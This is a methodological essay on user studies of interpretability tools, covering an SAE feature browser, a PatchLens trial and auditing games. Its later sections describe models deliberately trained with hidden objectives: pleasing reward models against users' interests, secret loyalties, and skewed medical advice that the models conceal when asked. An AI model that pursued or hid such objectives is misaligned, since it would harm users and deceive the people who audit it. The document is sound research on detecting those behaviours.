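One chart is meant to expose bad labels. The program ranks snippets by how strongly they activate the feature and by how closely they match the label, then plots one ranking against the other. If the label is good, the snippets lie near the diagonal. In the paper's example, a feature with a label about plants responded strongly to a snippet about a factory, which showed the user that the feature was partly responding to the word "plant".

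Twelve computer science students tried the browser. All knew something about SAEs, and three had experience in explainability research. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their own. They then rated ten statements, such as "It is easy to use the system", on a five-point scale. The averages ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. Of the 120 ratings, 116 were "agree" or "strongly agree" and four were neutral.

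Ratings this uniform are hard to learn from. Nobody used a second tool, so there is nothing to compare a 4.5 with. The students had also just spent an hour with the people who built the browser, which may have raised their ratings.

The "negative emotions" task could have produced an objective score, but the paper doesn't report how many students found a suitable feature or how long they took. Scoring it would have required an answer key, which would not have been easy to write because the 26 SAEs have about 426,000 features in total, and there may be dozens for anger, grief and fear, with none clearly the best.

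The free exploration has the same weakness as an unchecked insight count. Many students reported unexpected discoveries about features, and the developers present this as a strength of the interactive design, but nobody established whether the discoveries were true. One student said that steering sometimes took several attempts to produce a meaningful insight. This may be ordinary trial and error or a forking path, and the study provides no way to tell which.

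The paper's conclusion that the browser "enhances interpretability research" therefore goes further than the evidence. The study does show that students who know about SAEs can learn to use the browser in 20 minutes and enjoy it. The developers acknowledge that their tasks may not reflect real research and that novices might struggle more. With little extra effort, they could have given half the students an ordinary label search and asked both groups to find features that the developers had already tested and described.

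### PatchLens and an inconclusive trial

Lincroft and colleagues ran a controlled trial of PatchLens, their browser tool for the logit lens and activation patching. They recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, a popular interactive guide to how a small language model is built. Sixty-one participants remained after exclusions, which were mainly for inconsistent answers about their background. They worked through their assigned tool, then answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models produce text.

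| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Rating of own understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

Transformer Explainer users scored 1.22 questions higher on knowledge than PatchLens users, with a 95% interval from 0.34 lower to 2.78 higher. The trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least 2.20 questions, which is about what the formula gives for groups of this size. To reliably detect a true difference of 1.22, it would have needed almost 100 people in each group.

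Lincroft and colleagues are careful not to call this a tie, since the interval is compatible with a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer but practically rules out a meaningful one for PatchLens on these questions. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the Transformer Explainer group began with more interest in learning about AI. Neither group took a test beforehand, so nobody knows how much either group learned.

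They interpret the result as evidence about the test itself. One question's answers referred to the model's "weights", a word that Transformer Explainer uses and PatchLens's tutorial doesn't, so someone could have understood the idea without recognising the word. This explanation is reasonable, but that question accounts for only a quarter of the difference.

A more serious limitation is that the questions covered only what both tools could teach. None tested whether people could interpret a patch, which is the main thing PatchLens offers. A better test would show people the result of a new patch and ask what they can conclude from it. One PatchLens user wrote about the drag-and-drop patching, "I don't think I got it to work", so users might have done poorly on such a test.

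Of the PatchLens users, 66% wrote their own prompts, compared with 3% of Transformer Explainer users, a gap that even a small trial can detect. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial encourages people to try their own, while Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded. The gap therefore partly reflects how the tools work and isn't a direct measure of curiosity or learning.

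Many people typed a question from the tutorial but changed its subject. After a unit about whether the model could remember the user's favourite colour from an earlier conversation, one person asked about a favourite pet. Fourteen people built their own arithmetic patterns after seeing an example. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that whether people explore depends more on which questions a tool has taught them to ask than on what it permits. If so, a feature browser that demonstrated one good near-miss test might lead its users to write more near-miss tests.

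Of the four measures of user experience, only mental demand differed clearly. It was lower (*p* = 0.009), and the difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. Lower mental demand isn't obviously good, though, because in Kaur and colleagues' experiment with census data, ready-made charts saved people a lot of work but made their answers worse.

PatchLens users also rated their own understanding slightly higher than the other group did, although they answered 57% of the questions correctly and the other group answered 67%. The differences are small enough to be chance, but self-ratings alone would not have shown that PatchLens users might be doing worse.

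### Models with something to hide

Unlike these studies, auditing games give people a hidden fact about a model to discover. One group trains a model to behave badly in a specific way, and another group investigates without knowing what the behavior is. These games are the closest thing interpretability has to the fictional plots in the VAST contests.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models (programs that score answers during training) favour, even when this was bad for the user. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams looked for anything worrying about the model and tried to find the cause, and three discovered the hidden objective. Their methods included examining SAE features, provoking the model with unusual prompts and searching its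 training data.

This result is encouraging evidence that people can find a planted objective, but much weaker evidence that a feature browser helps them do it. The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only send prompts, so we can't separate what the features contributed from what the data did. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with less access.

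*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't disclose when asked. The investigator is an AI agent, so the researchers could repeat the audits with different tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone failed to help the agent identify the behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar result with people, where a good score on a simpler test did not guarantee success at the real task.

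Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts and read the answers. A browser that narrows the search might help people more than agents, because an agent can read hundreds of answers without getting tired. How the models were trained also mattered. Behaviours that a model had learned from synthetic documents were easier to find than those it had learned from demonstrations, so a benchmark built with only one method could make a tool look better or worse than it is.

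### A sound study of a feature browser

The next step is an auditing game with enough people, and with features as the only difference between the tools. The participants would be sixty people who have worked with SAE features but did not help build the browser. Each would spend 45 minutes on each of six versions of one open-weight model, using the browser for three and a baseline tool for the other three. Half would start with the browser and half with the baseline. Because everyone would use both tools, differences in skill between people would largely cancel out.

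The baseline tool should have the same text box, searchable collection of the model's past answers and space for notes as the browser, but it should not show the model's features. Participants should get the same amount of training on each tool. If the baseline were only a chat window, better results with the browser might just show that a searchable collection is useful. Participants could use the same AI assistant with either tool, as many would at work.

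Twelve versions of the model would each have a hidden behaviour, such as giving worse medical advice to anyone who mentions a certain insurer. Six others would go through similar training on harmless text, so participants couldn't assume that every model had a hidden behaviour. For each tool, every participant would get two models with a hidden behaviour and one without.

The researchers would teach half of the behaviours through synthetic documents and half through demonstrations. They would keep all the behaviours unpublished so that an AI assistant could not have memorised the answers. Before the study, they would check that each behaviour appears on new prompts, that asking the model about the behaviour doesn't reveal it, and that the SAE still reconstructs the altered model's activations well. They should keep behaviours that no feature seems to match, since dropping them would remove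 the cases where the browser is likely to fail.

After each investigation, participants would describe the hidden behaviour and its trigger in one sentence, or write "nothing found", and state how confident they were. Two graders who didn't know which tool the participant had used would compare the description with the planted behaviour. The main result would be the share of hidden behaviours that participants identified correctly, and the researchers would also report how often participants claimed to find something in models with nothing hidden. A bonus for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones would discourage guessing. Participants would not think aloud, and the researchers would publish the scoring rules and analysis plan before starting.

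Suppose people identify 40% of the hidden behaviours with the baseline and 60% with the browser. To detect this difference 80% of the time, the number of investigations needed with each tool is about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² = 94

Only models with a hidden behaviour count towards this, and each person investigates two of them with each tool, so 47 people would be enough. Sixty people would provide 120 investigations with each tool, which allows for dropouts and for the fact that investigations of the same model, or by the same person, aren't fully independent. Each behaviour would be investigated ten times with each tool, which is enough to see whether one or two behaviours are responsible for the whole result.

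The sessions would take 270 hours in total and cost $27,000 at $100 an hour, not counting training the models. If people did equally well with both tools, the 95% interval would extend about 12 percentage points either way, so the study could rule out a larger benefit from the browser. An AI agent could investigate the same 18 models with both tools at little extra cost. Comparing its results with those of the 60 people would show whether agents can stand in for people in later studies.
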